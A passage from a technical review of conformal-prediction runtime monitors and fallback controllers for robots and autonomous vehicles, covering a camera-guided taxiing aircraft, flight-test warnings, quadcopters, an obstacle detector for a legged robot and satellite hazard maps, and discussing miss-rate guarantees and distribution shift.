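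Models can also bound the time a controller needs to recover, though many guarantees in control theory leave it out. *Adaptive Controller For Simultaneous Spacecraft Attitude Tracking And Reaction Wheel Fault Detection* (2025) proves that a spacecraft with faulty reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn it, will eventually point in the right direction, but this result gives a monitor no deadline to check. Another theorem in the paper establishes exponential convergence, which yields a time only if the rate is known. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) similarly object that a standard form of stability limits how far a disturbed robot strays but does not ensure that it resumes its task quickly. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) report that existing fallback designs also set no real-time deadline for correcting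 an unsafe course.

*Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* gives the closest model-based counterpart to Shojaei's certificate, a bound on recovery time for an adaptive controller when the system's equations are known except for some parameters. In a single simulated run from one starting point, the bound was 2.324 seconds, more than four times the 0.528 seconds the controller took. A conformal deadline would normally be closer to the observed recovery times, since it is one of them. But the model-based bound holds in every case that satisfies its assumptions, while a conformal deadline allows a fraction α of cases to exceed it.

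Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify the fallback but not the main controller. They compute a tube of states around the path the fallback would follow, and the fallback is sure to converge from any state in the tube. The main controller may take any action that keeps the system inside the tube. A monitor predicts when the system will leave, and that moment is the latest certified time to switch to the fallback.

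Their theorem also gives a recovery time. Let L be the distance from the fallback's path at the switch, in a suitable metric, γ the rate at which the fallback shrinks that distance, and d a bound on disturbances and model error. After a time t the distance is at most

e^(−γt) L + (d/γ)(1 − e^(−γt)).

Setting this equal to a target distance and solving for t gives a deadline for the fallback, provided the target is larger than d/γ. In the quadrotor simulation, γ was 0.14 per second, so without disturbances the fallback takes about five seconds to halve the distance. The guarantee also requires d to be at most γr, where r is the radius of the tube, because otherwise a disturbance could push the quadrotor out faster than the fallback pulls it in.

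The quadrotor had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size in gusting wind. It reached its goal safely in all 20 trials, taking an average of 5.2 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for a method that continually blends the main controller's commands with those of a backup. In seven trials the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching there worked every time. The quadrotor never left the tube, even though some gusts exceeded the limit in the theorem. The team also ran a simplified version on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line.

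A tube of this kind would make a good hard limit for Shojaei's design. Inside it, the adaptive controller could disturb the spacecraft as much as it needed to identify the fault, and would give up at the conformal deadline. But the tube comes from a model of the fallback on a working machine. Its margin, d ≤ γr, covers gusts and small modelling errors but not a reversed actuator, which makes the delivered torque differ from the commanded torque by twice the command. The engineer would need a tube for each type of fault, or one small enough to hold for all of them, and would again have to list the faults in advance.

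## A taxiing aircraft that must detect when its camera estimates fail

A recovery deadline starts when the detector raises an alarm, so it doesn't help with faults the detector misses. Split conformal prediction can also limit the rate of missed faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) used it this way for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

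The aircraft has to follow the centre line of a runway at 5 metres per second without straying more than 6 metres to either side. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 labelled images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all of clear mornings. In clear weather the estimates were good enough to steer by. In 20 simulated runs, rain started after 20 seconds. The estimates degraded immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

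Retraining the network on rain would fix this case but not others. Sinha and colleagues instead assumed that there will always be some conditions in which the network fails. The aircraft therefore needs to detect the failure and stop safely without the camera.

### A plan to stop without the camera

Every camera estimate has some error, so the first design step is to define how much error counts as failure. An estimate is reliable if its heading is within 7 degrees of the true value and its sideways position is within 1.3 metres. Errors within these limits form the *error set*, and an estimate whose error falls outside it is a *perception fault*. The controller has to tolerate any error in the set, and the monitor has to detect errors outside it.

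The fallback is to brake to a stop using only the aircraft's speed, which onboard encoders measure correctly in any weather. But an aircraft close to the edge and pointing outwards may roll off the runway before it stops, so the controller has to keep it out of such positions while the camera still works.

It does this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer optimises a short plan at every time step, carries out the first command and plans again. Here the computer makes two plans, one that continues taxiing and a fallback that stops the aircraft on the runway. The fallback must keep the aircraft on the runway for every disturbance within known bounds and every estimation error in the error set. Both plans begin with the same command, so the aircraft can still follow either one after carrying it out.

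A rough calculation shows how much this restricts the controller. An aircraft that brakes steadily from 5 metres per second to zero in five seconds rolls 12.5 metres. If its heading is off by 7 degrees, it drifts 1.5 metres sideways. With a position error of 1.3 metres, it could stop 2.8 metres from where the controller expected, even without wind. When the estimated heading is straight down the runway, the controller must therefore keep the estimated position within about 3.2 metres of the centre line. A larger error set would require the aircraft to stay closer to the centre, while with a smaller one, more estimates would count as faults and trigger stops.

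If the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft switches to the fallback plan from the previous step, when the estimate was still reliable. That plan doesn't use the faulty estimate, so an alarm at the first faulty step is early enough. If there is no alarm, the computer can always find a valid fallback plan, because the rest of the old one, extended by one step at a standstill, is still valid. Sinha and colleagues prove from this that the aircraft never leaves the runway if a valid plan exists at the start and every estimate before the alarm lies in the error set.

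The proof requires the planner to account for every possible disturbance and error. For nonlinear systems, which include the taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of them instead. This makes the computation practical but the theorem's guarantee less certain.

They also simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road, with landing as its fallback. One version looked for a landing path only after its vision failed, and it came down on the road. The fallback-safe version slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a path that could reach the far side.

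### Calibrating on the first fault of each run

The theorem assumes an alarm no later than the first fault, but the monitor can't measure the estimation error directly while the aircraft taxis. Instead, it uses an *anomaly score*, which is the size of an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder is a network that compresses each image to 64 numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It is trained on images from the same clear mornings as the estimator, and it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. A high score suggests that the position estimate may be wrong, but doesn't prove it.

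Calibration determines how high the score must be to trigger an alarm.

1. Taxi the aircraft with the fallback-safe controller in the range of weather expected in deployment. During these runs the simulator's true position triggers the fallback at the first fault, so even the calibration runs stay on the runway.
2. Keep only the runs that had a fault. From each, record the anomaly score at the first faulty step. Call this set of scores A and their number |A|.
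3. In operation, compare the current anomaly score with the scores in A at every step. Raise an alarm unless it ranks below nearly all of them, with α determining how many it may fall below without being considered safe.

The third step computes the usual conformal threshold, but with the negative of the anomaly score as the nonconformity score, because the detector does worst when the anomaly score is low at a fault. If 33 calibration runs had faults and α is 0.1, then k = ⌈34 × 0.9⌉ = 31, and the alarm threshold is the 31st highest anomaly score, which is the third lowest. By the rank argument, the score at the first fault of a new faulty run falls below this threshold with probability 3/34, or 8.8 percent.

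The rank rule comes from *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), in which Luo, Zhao and colleagues used it to warn drivers of collisions and to predict when a robot would fail to grasp an object. They calibrated on unsafe cases alone, which is Mondrian conformal prediction applied to a single class, and needed only about 1/α of them. Their guarantee covered one warning decision at a time, but an aircraft checks its anomaly score at every step, and consecutive scores are strongly correlated because consecutive images look alike.

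Sinha and colleagues avoid that difficulty by looking only at the first fault. A miss means that the monitor raised no alarm at any step up to and including the first faulty one, so the probability of a miss is at most the probability of no alarm at the first faulty step. Each run again contributes a single score, so the correlation between its steps doesn't matter. Alarms at earlier steps can only reduce the number of misses, though they may also stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

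Combining this with the controller's theorem gives the end-to-end bound:

P(the aircraft stays within its limits for the whole run) ≥ 1 − α − 1/(|A|+1) − TV.

The term 1/(|A|+1) comes from rounding. Sinha and colleagues subtract it from the tolerance before calibrating, which almost always gives the same threshold as the ordinary formula for k. Only faulty runs count toward |A|, so a thousand clear-weather runs without a fault would leave it at zero.

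TV is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions of what happens at the first fault, including the true state, the estimate and the anomaly score. Sinha and colleagues show that it is zero when the environment has the same distribution in deployment as in calibration and the deployed fallback-safe controller also collected the calibration data. The second condition rules out closed-loop shift. Changing the error set causes such a shift because the planner then leaves different margins, but changing the alarm threshold doesn't, for the same reason that changing a recovery deadline doesn't.

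One step in the proof needs repair. It considers only deployment runs with no alarm before the first fault, which tend to have low anomaly scores. The calibration runs were not selected this way, so the two distributions can differ even if the weather is the same. The repair is to compare each deployment run with a hypothetical run that has the same weather and disturbances but ignores any alarm before the first fault. The two runs are identical until the first alarm, so any fault missed in the real run is also missed in the hypothetical one. The hypothetical runs have the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the rank argument applies to them directly.

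This comparison also gives a slightly stronger result. If a fraction β of runs would have a fault, the chance that a run contains a missed fault is at most αβ, because a run without a fault has none to miss.

### A hundred calibration runs in mixed weather

To test the design, Sinha and colleagues collected 100 calibration runs and 900 test runs in X-Plane. Every run began in clear weather. Each had a one-in-three chance that the view would deteriorate, starting after 13 to 19 seconds and worsening for five seconds. The deterioration took one of seven forms: darkness, motion blur, image noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the tarmac, or falling snow with snow on the tarmac. Severity ranged from barely noticeable to almost complete loss of visibility.

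The missed-fault rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance tested. At a total tolerance of 5 percent, including the rounding term, the monitor almost never stopped the aircraft in a run without a fault. At 10 percent, the aircraft never broke its limits. Over 80 percent of the runs that the monitor had interrupted ended in failure when replayed without the fallback.

The remaining interruptions, just under a fifth, were not needed to keep the aircraft on the runway. Many may still have been correct by the monitor's definition, since an estimate can leave the error set without causing an accident. This also helps explain how a monitor allowed to miss 10 percent of faults could have no violations. For example, an alarm that comes one step late counts as a miss, but the aircraft may still stop in time.

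Sinha and colleagues emphasise that calibration took far less data than training the network. They don't report |A|, but their rule requires at least 20 faulty runs for a 5 percent total tolerance, and a one-in-three chance of bad weather makes more than about 40 unlikely. The alarm threshold was therefore based on a few dozen numbers.

With only 33 faulty runs and α = 0.1, about 35 percent of calibration sets would give a monitor that misses more than 10 percent of faults. To be 95 percent confident that a particular set keeps the miss rate within 10 percent, the engineer must lower the threshold from the third-lowest score to the lowest. Luo and colleagues point out that an average failure rate is informative for a driver, who may meet one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but that a company with a large fleet also has to worry about failures that occur together. The conformal guarantee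 does not rule out such failures, which could happen if a snowstorm affected every aircraft at an airport.

The pooled guarantee also does little to limit missed faults in any one kind of weather. If all seven kinds caused equally many faults, a monitor could miss 70 percent of the faults in falling snow and still meet an overall 10 percent limit on missed faults by catching all the others. Separate 10 percent guarantees would require at least nine faulty runs of each kind, or 63 in total, but 20 to 40 runs provide only three to six of each.

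### Weather that calibration left out

All the test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the total variation distance between the two distributions was zero by design. It is harder to say what happens in fog, which was not among the seven kinds of weather.

Fog might well produce a high anomaly score, since the autoencoder has never trained on it, but the calibration gives no evidence either way. Suppose fog causes 20 percent of the faults in deployment and the monitor misses all of them. If it misses 10 percent of the other, familiar faults, its overall miss rate is 0.8 × 10 + 20 = 28 percent. The monitor would be even more likely to miss a fault that leaves the image looking normal. For example, a fresh line of tar beside the centre line might cause an error in the position estimate but still be easy for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

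Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples of the faults it is meant to catch, and that nobody can bound TV tightly without further assumptions. They have in mind an operator who knows roughly what conditions to expect, such as one who trained a system on American runways and can make some trial runs in Europe before using it there. The argument works well for that operator, but it offers much less to someone worried about conditions that nobody has thought of, which is what many people understand by "out of distribution".

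Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect of a failure type missing from the calibration data. Their warning system compares a simulated quadcopter's current state with states where earlier flights became unsafe, and they calibrated it on 25 such states with α = 0.05. The quadcopter could hit pillars in the upper or lower half of a room, depending mostly on where it started. They calibrated three versions, with none, a quarter or half of the flights starting in the upper half, and tested each on five mixtures of upper and lower starts.

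When calibration included both halves, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent for every mixture of test flights, even when they all started in the half that had supplied only a quarter of the calibration flights. When calibration left out the upper half, the miss rate rose steeply as more test flights started there. The monitor therefore worked when the frequency of known failures changed, but not when a new kind of failure appeared.

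They also derive a lower bound on coverage of 1 − α − (2d − d²)N/(N+1), where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states and N is the number of unsafe calibration states. (The inequality is printed backwards in the theorem, but the proof gives this direction.) The bound is looser than necessary. Their alarm region is fixed before the new flight begins, so the simple argument for a fixed threshold applies and coverage falls by at most d. If half the failures are of a new kind, the simple bound limits the miss rate to 55 percent, while theirs limits it to 77 percent.

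Both bounds help only if an engineer can put an upper limit on how common the new failures will be. For example, an engineer who is confident that unfamiliar weather will cause at most 2 percent of faults can add two percentage points to the permitted miss rate when planning. That limit has to come from weather records or judgement, because it can't be estimated from the calibration runs.

### Warnings for test pilots

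In November 2025, Feldman and colleagues applied the quadcopter method to flight testing, where pilots fly demanding manoeuvres to learn how an aircraft handles. The aim is to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. In their example, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, and the flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity.

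They simulated flights using a simple model from members of the US Air Force's test pilot school, drawing its uncertain parameters at random, until 50 flights had become unsafe. From each of these, they took the readings 0.25 seconds before the limit. These readings have the same role as the first faults in the taxiing experiment, but they took them before the limit because an alarm at the limit would come too late for the pilot.

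The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings, using a linear model fitted only to safe flights. It then measures the distance from the prediction to the nearest unsafe example and to the nearest safe one. The score is the first distance squared minus the second distance squared, and a low score triggers an alarm.

Calibration uses full conformal prediction, so all 50 unsafe flights can serve both as examples for comparison and as calibration data, whereas the split method would have to divide them. Using nearest neighbours also avoids the refitting that full conformal prediction normally needs. The method scores each unsafe example by its distance to the nearest other unsafe example and uses the k-th smallest score as the threshold. Strictly, the new point should be among the possible neighbours too. Including it could only shorten the distances,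 so leaving it out keeps the threshold the same or raises it. A higher threshold can only add alarms, so the guarantee against misses still holds. Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe flight doesn't affect the argument, because that distance is the same with or without the new point.

The detector raises a few more alarms than necessary. With 50 unsafe flights, average coverage can exceed its target by about four percentage points, twice the excess possible in split conformal prediction. The Beta law for coverage with a single calibration set also doesn't apply exactly. In the earlier quadcopter study, Feldman and colleagues repeated a toy calibration 1,000 times with 30 unsafe points, and coverage generally stayed close to the target.

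For the flight-test monitor, they repeated the procedure on ten datasets and tested each monitor on 500 flights. The average miss rate was within the bound at every tolerance. At the same tolerance, the monitor raised fewer false alarms than versions that skipped the prediction step, replaced it with generic data compression, or used only the current sideways acceleration. The one method that did better applied the known acceleration limit to the predicted acceleration. This is unsurprising when the limit is a single number, but the nearest-neighbour score is meant for cases where no such formula exists, such as limits that depend on a slow structural analysis or a pilot's judgement.

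Feldman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and the simulation limits what it establishes. A quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to react to a signal, so it leaves almost no time for the aircraft to respond. The simulated pilot also follows a fixed sequence of rudder inputs, whereas a real pilot would react to the aircraft.

The guarantee is also an average over all the aircraft the simulator might generate, while a test pilot flies only one. In the simulation, the parameters and the rudder inputs fully determine the flight, so if the monitor misses the danger once, it will miss it every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre with that aircraft. A 5 percent miss rate therefore means that about one unsafe aircraft in twenty never gets a timely warning during that manoeuvre.

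### Steering around the flagged states

An engineer with a calibrated set of dangerous states might want the robot to avoid them instead of waiting for an alarm. Feldman and colleagues tried this with the quadcopter, whose original controller collided in 52 percent of flights because it had no information about the obstacles. They set the planner to treat the flagged region as an obstacle. The collision rate fell only to 32 percent, and the remaining collisions clustered at the corners of the real obstacles.

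This is a direct example of closed-loop shift. The calibrated region contains at least a fraction 1−α of the original controller's failures. A new controller that stays out of the region can fail only outside it, so the region covers none of its failures.

The alternative kept the original controller until its planned path entered the flagged region, then switched to a backup that steered towards a recorded safe flight. Until the switch, the quadcopter behaved as it had in calibration, and the warning remained valid. Collisions fell to 14 percent over 50 flights with α = 0.1. If the backup never failed, the limit would be αβ = 0.1 × 0.52, or about 5 percent. A larger comparison, with 500 flights at each of ten tolerances, came close to this limit, but the limit is only a heuristic because the backup has no guarantee of working.

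They also flew a real quadcopter 30 times after a person had watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe. The modified controller avoided some of the behaviour the person had objected to, such as flying through a ladder. Its warning score never crossed the threshold in simulation but occasionally did in the real flights, probably because the real quadcopter did not follow the simulated dynamics exactly.

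### Calibration on successful runs

Several other monitors from 2025 and 2026 calibrate on successful runs, so their guarantee limits how many successful runs they interrupt. A threshold calibrated on failed runs instead limits how many failures the monitor misses.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) takes the highest anomaly score from each of 19 successful runs of a task and uses the largest of the 19 as that task's alarm threshold. A new successful run exceeds this threshold with probability at most 1/20. The same arithmetic gives a 5 percent miss rate when the 19 runs are failures, but with successful runs it limits only false alarms. A detector that produced random numbers could be calibrated the same way and still miss 95 percent of failures.

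The reasons for using successful runs are mostly practical. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that capable robots fail in varied ways that are hard to predict, and that collecting examples of failure is difficult and doesn't scale. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that people won't use a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. It also concedes that no method can guarantee that it will detect failures without failure data or assumptions about how conditions will change.

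The choice should depend on which error does more harm. Sinha and colleagues' choice makes sense for a taxiing aircraft, because a needless stop causes a delay of a few minutes, while a missed fault can let the aircraft run off the taxiway. For a robot that sorts laundry, frequent interruptions may be the bigger problem. An engineer with data from both failed and successful runs can set the threshold from the failures and use the successes to measure the false-alarm rate. If that rate is too high, the anomaly score needs improving, because no threshold can lower the rate without missing more faults.

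Calibrating on successful runs doesn't avoid the problem of distribution shift either. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on tasks the robot already knows and then monitors new ones, where its false-alarm guarantee no longer strictly applies. In the experiments, successful runs scored similarly on known and new tasks, which is encouraging but may not hold for other tasks. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain at the same time. This reduces false alarms from harmless novelty, but it misses failures that show only one of the two signs.

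*SAFECAST* (2026) adds deliberately altered runs to the training data, the calibration data or both to prepare for shift. This improved failure detection in simulation and on real robot arms, but detection may still get worse for alterations outside the chosen set, which is the same limitation as for the aircraft in fog. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) is closer in purpose to the taxiing aircraft. It uses a conformal threshold on the highest predicted probability of a spill during the planned movement to decide when a robot handling a bottle should switch to its fallback.

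When the geometry of the scene is known, an aircraft can also check its camera estimates against it. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests whether the runway corners found by a neural network are consistent with a view of the actual runway from a single camera position. The check needs no examples of fog or snow, because bad weather that scatters the corner estimates will make them inconsistent. It fails if the errors are perfectly correlated, since the corners can then fit a wrong position perfectly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that consistency checks also tend to be specific to one application and to require expert knowledge. They suit a runway of known size, but many places where robots work have no such fixed geometry.

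## An obstacle detector calibrated over all of a robot's viewpoints

The taxiing aircraft's guarantee holds only if the deployed controller also collected the calibration data. A robot that enlarges its obstacle estimates by a conformal threshold can't easily meet that condition, because the enlargement changes the robot's route. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), from Princeton University, introduced a way to calibrate an obstacle detector so that its error bound holds on any route. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the work in a longer version under the same title.

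Mei and colleagues use a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that has to cross an 8-by-8-metre room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained neural network called 3DETR draws boxes around the objects in the robot's depth-camera data, and a planner steers the robot around the boxes. If a box is too small, part of a chair lies in space that the planner treats as free. The researchers call this a misdetection. Enlarging every box by a wide enough margin prevents it, and conformal prediction can set the margin.

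### How larger boxes change the route

Suppose a robot 50 centimetres wide has to get past a chair that stands 52 centimetres from a wall. It can go through the gap or take a longer route around the far side of the chair. On the way to the gap, the camera faces the front of the chair, and the detector's box usually falls 2 centimetres short of the chair's edge, and occasionally 6. From the far side, the detector misses the chair's splayed legs, and the box falls 30 centimetres short.

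With the original boxes, the gap looks at least 54 centimetres wide, so the robot always takes it. An engineer who calibrates on these runs sees no error above 6 centimetres and might get that as the threshold. But enlarging the box by that much usually makes the gap look only 48 centimetres wide. The robot then goes around the far side, where the enlarged box still leaves 24 centimetres of the chair uncovered. Coverage on this route is zero, although calibration was meant to guarantee 90 percent.

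Recalibrating on the new route would give a threshold of 30 centimetres. The larger boxes might then make the robot take a third route with different errors, so an engineer who recalibrates this way may need many rounds.

### One score for each room

Mei and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring rooms instead of runs. In each calibration room, they run the detector from every viewpoint in a fixed set S. They then find the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes enclose all the visible parts of the chairs from every one of those viewpoints. If e(s, E) is the enlargement needed at viewpoint s in room E, the room's nonconformity score is

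U(E) = max e(s, E), taken over all s in S.

In the example, the score is 30 centimetres whichever way the robot walks.

The calibration rooms and the new room are independent draws from one distribution, so the usual rank argument applies to their scores. With probability at least 1−α, the new room's score is at most the conformal threshold q. The enlarged boxes then enclose the chairs from every viewpoint in S. Since the robot visits only some of those viewpoints,

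max e(s, E) over the visited s ≤ U(E) ≤ q,

and every estimate it makes during the run is correct. The first inequality holds for any selection of viewpoints in S, even one that depends on q or on what the robot saw earlier. An engineer can therefore change the planner without recalibrating the detector.

Correct estimates yield a collision bound only if the planner stays within space it knows to be free and accounts for the robot's momentum. Mei and colleagues therefore forbid any state from which the robot would eventually collide whatever it did. The calibration ignores parts of chairs that are hidden from the camera, so the planner treats hidden areas as unknown and stays out of them. With such a planner, the collision rate over new rooms is at most α.

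Mei and colleagues also calibrate at a stricter level to guard, with 99 percent confidence, against an unlucky calibration set. For 400 rooms and α = 0.15, the ordinary rule would set the threshold at the 341st smallest score. Under the Beta law, the threshold must be the 357th, which is like using the ordinary rule with α at about 0.11 and leaves 43 calibration rooms above the threshold instead of 59.

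The resulting threshold was 0.75 metres, which is added to each side of a detected box. A perfectly detected chair half a metre wide therefore becomes an obstacle 2 metres wide, a quarter of the width of the room.

### Combining successive estimates

The robot can recover some of this space by combining its estimates as it walks. After each new image, it keeps as occupied only the intersection of the new occupied region with the old one. This is safe whenever the room's score is under the threshold, because every estimate then contains the chairs and so does their intersection. Combining estimates doesn't raise the bound on the failure rate, since the guarantee already covers all viewpoints in the room at once.

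The space the robot recovers depends on how much the estimates vary. Suppose one box falls 60 centimetres short of a chair's left edge. Once enlarged by 75 centimetres, it extends 15 centimetres beyond that edge, and the intersection reduces the margin there to 15 centimetres for the rest of the run. If the detector always drew a perfect box, the margin would stay at 75 centimetres. The intersection also removes false boxes that appear in only one view.

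The drawback is that if even one box falls more than 75 centimetres short, the planner permanently marks part of the chair as free. The guarantee allows this in up to 15 percent of rooms.

### A hundred simulated rooms

Mei and colleagues calibrated and tested the method in a physics simulator. Each room contained one to five randomly placed chairs from a varied collection of professional furniture models. The robot had 140 seconds to come within a metre of a goal about 7 metres away.

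The robot never collided in 100 new rooms, although α = 0.15 allowed for collisions in up to 15 percent of them. Mei and colleagues report that it reached the goal slightly less often with the conformal method than with the alternatives they tested. One alternative enlarged each box more when the detector was less confident. With that method, the robot reached the goal in 97 percent of rooms, compared with 90 percent for the conformal method, but misdetections occurred in 67 percent of rooms, compared with 7 percent.

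Mei and colleagues mainly compared their worst-case version with one that also used conformal prediction but bounded the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints. The averaged version's threshold was only 0.05 metres. At every permitted failure rate they tested, it had misdetections in more rooms than permitted, while the worst-case version stayed within the limit.

The paper attributes the difference to closed-loop shift, but the averaged version also allows 15 percent of individual views to be wrong, which is too weak for a run of many views even if the route never changes. The warehouse robot's single-step bounds have the same problem. A cleaner test of closed-loop shift would have calibrated on the largest error in each run under the original planner.

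In a further experiment, Mei and colleagues deliberately changed the route by making the planner give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal, which moved the visited viewpoints further from the calibration distribution. The averaged version's misdetection rate rose from 54 to 64 percent, and the worst-case version's rose from 0 to 2 percent. But the averaged version's collision rate fell from 14 to 2 percent. A misdetection causes a collision only if the robot walks into the part of the chair that the detector missed, and the robot evidently did so less often on the new routes.

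The averaged version was fairly safe in the randomly furnished rooms. When Mei and colleagues varied the permitted failure rate between 5 and 20 percent, it avoided collisions in 95 to 99 percent of rooms, which met the collision target at every level. It missed the target only in a harder test with a single chair directly between the robot and its goal. The guarantee of correct boxes is therefore much stricter than these simulated rooms required, and the robot completed fewer tasks because of it.

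### Thirty rooms with real chairs

In the harder physical trials, Mei and colleagues arranged real chairs in 30 layouts, including clusters, hidden goals and passages about 1.8 metres wide. Expanding the boxes on both sides of such a passage by the threshold left only about 0.4 metres of free space. The robot ran each layout once with the worst-case threshold and once with the averaged one.

In the hardware trials, the robot avoided collisions 90 percent of the time (27 of 30 trials) with the worst-case threshold. With the averaged threshold, it collided in half of the trials and had misdetections in all of them. The reported safety gain of 40 percent is the difference between collision rates of 50 and 10 percent. The robot also reached the goal more often with the more cautious worst-case threshold, and its successful paths were about as long as the baseline's.

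Mei and colleagues report that the worst-case threshold cut misdetections by 93.3 percent. Since the baseline had misdetections in all 30 trials, this leaves two trials with misdetections. Three trials had collisions, so at least one collision must have had another cause, such as an error in the robot's estimate of its own position or in the model of how it moves.

They then raised the robot's average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second and tested it in 15 new layouts. It collided in three, reached the goal in eight and did neither in four. The averaged version collided in ten and reached the goal in five. The robot's collision rate of 20 percent is above the 15 percent limit, but a robot with a true rate of exactly 15 percent would collide in three or more of 15 trials about 40 percent of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the guarantee, but 15 trials are too few to confirm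 it.

Strictly, the guarantee didn't apply to any of these trials, because the threshold came from simulated rooms. Those rooms had one to five chairs, while the 30 slower trials used four to eight. More chairs give the detector more chances to make a large error. If each chair is misdetected independently, and a room with three chairs has a 15 percent chance of at least one misdetection, a room with six has a 28 percent chance. Mei and colleagues tried to keep the other differences between simulation and reality small by using depth measurements, which differ less between the two than colour images do.

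### Reducing the margin

A better detector needs a smaller margin. Mei and colleagues retrained 3DETR on 100 more rooms, which reduced the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 metres. The standard training loss for boxes penalises underestimating a box's size as much as overestimating it, though only underestimating is dangerous. They replaced it with a loss that counts the uncovered part of the true box separately from the excess part of the predicted one, so engineers can give the uncovered part more weight.

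Retraining leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 400 rooms divided equally between the two, the threshold was 0.64 metres and the robot reached the goal in 94 percent of rooms. Using 300 for retraining and 100 for calibration raised the threshold to 0.93 metres and lowered the success rate to 76 percent. With 100 calibration rooms, 99 percent confidence requires setting the threshold at the 94th smallest score, so it depends on a few of the worst rooms.

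The shape of the boxes was a bigger problem. Their sides run parallel to the walls, so they fit a chair badly when it stands at an angle. When the chairs were randomly rotated, the threshold rose to 1.10 metres, and the robot often got stuck because the boxes left it no way through.

Mei and colleagues therefore replaced 3DETR with NU-MCC, a network that predicts how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. A point counts as occupied if its predicted distance is at most q, so raising q expands the occupied region, as enlarging the boxes does. They calibrated q on 300 rooms, again using the worst viewpoint in each. The robot still had no collisions in 100 test rooms. It took shorter paths than with boxes and reached the goal far more often, by 46 percent according to one part of the paper and 40 percent according to another.

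### Conditions on the guarantee

The set S is a finite sample of viewpoints. Mei and colleagues say checking every possible viewpoint would be infeasible, so they use the same sample for calibration and for planning routes. They give its size as 400 in their description of the main experiment and 2,000 in an appendix. Spread evenly over the floor, 400 positions would be about 40 centimetres apart and 2,000 would be about 18 centimetres apart. A walking robot also takes images between these positions, and the theorem doesn't cover errors that appear only in those images. The guarantee for "any planner" therefore applies only to planners that look at the room from viewpoints in S.

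The number of viewpoints also affects how well the robot can plan. It reached the goal in 90 percent of rooms with 2,000 viewpoints but only 47 percent with 1,050, probably because a sparse sample contains fewer usable routes. Misdetections increased from 1 to 7 percent, still within the limit.

The method also assumes that the robot knows its own position. If its estimate is off by 10 centimetres, every box is off by the same amount. An engineer with a reliable bound on this error could add it to the margin. Random sensor errors are easier to include, since each calibration room can have its own set of errors, one for each viewpoint. If the errors at a viewpoint change over time, the description of a viewpoint would have to include time. Mei and colleagues suggest this but don't test it.

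The intersection step requires obstacles to stay still, because if they move, space that was free a moment ago may now contain a person. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (2026) addresses moving obstacles by calibrating during operation.

Finally, new rooms must come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. Taking the worst viewpoint removes the shift that the robot causes by moving differently, but not a shift in the furniture. A glass table that the detector can't see would be a shift of this second kind, like fog for the taxiing aircraft. The method also makes such shifts harder to avoid, because scoring 400 rooms from 2,000 viewpoints takes 800,000 images, along with the true position of every obstacle. A simulator can produce these easily, but few engineers could collect them in real buildings. In practice, engineers therefore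 calibrate in simulation, which replaces closed-loop shift with the difference between simulation and reality.

That exchange may still be worthwhile, because an engineer can measure the gap between simulated and real rooms before deployment, while the effect of closed-loop shift depends on a route the robot has not yet chosen.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments* (2025) extends the approach from avoiding obstacles to tasks that depend on what the objects are, such as reaching one kind of object while avoiding another. The robot builds a map that labels each region by its contents, and conformal prediction turns this map into a set of possible maps that the planner uses. The aim is to complete the task with a probability the user chooses.

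### Hazard maps from satellite images

A robot that plans from an overhead image avoids closed-loop shift in its perception, because its route can't change an image taken in advance. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, COPPOL. A neural network estimates the probability that each pixel of a satellite image shows a hazard, such as a crater or a lake. Calibration sets the probability threshold for marking a pixel as hazardous. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to reach a goal, with a penalty for entering marked pixels.

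The guarantee is weaker than the one for the walking robot. It comes from conformal risk control, which extends split conformal prediction from the probability of a failure to the average size of a loss. Here the loss L is the share of an image's hazardous pixels that the map leaves unmarked. The map marks every pixel whose hazard probability is at least 1−λ, so raising λ marks more pixels and can only reduce the loss. With N calibration images, the rule chooses the smallest λ for which

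(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + 1)/(N+1) ≤ α.

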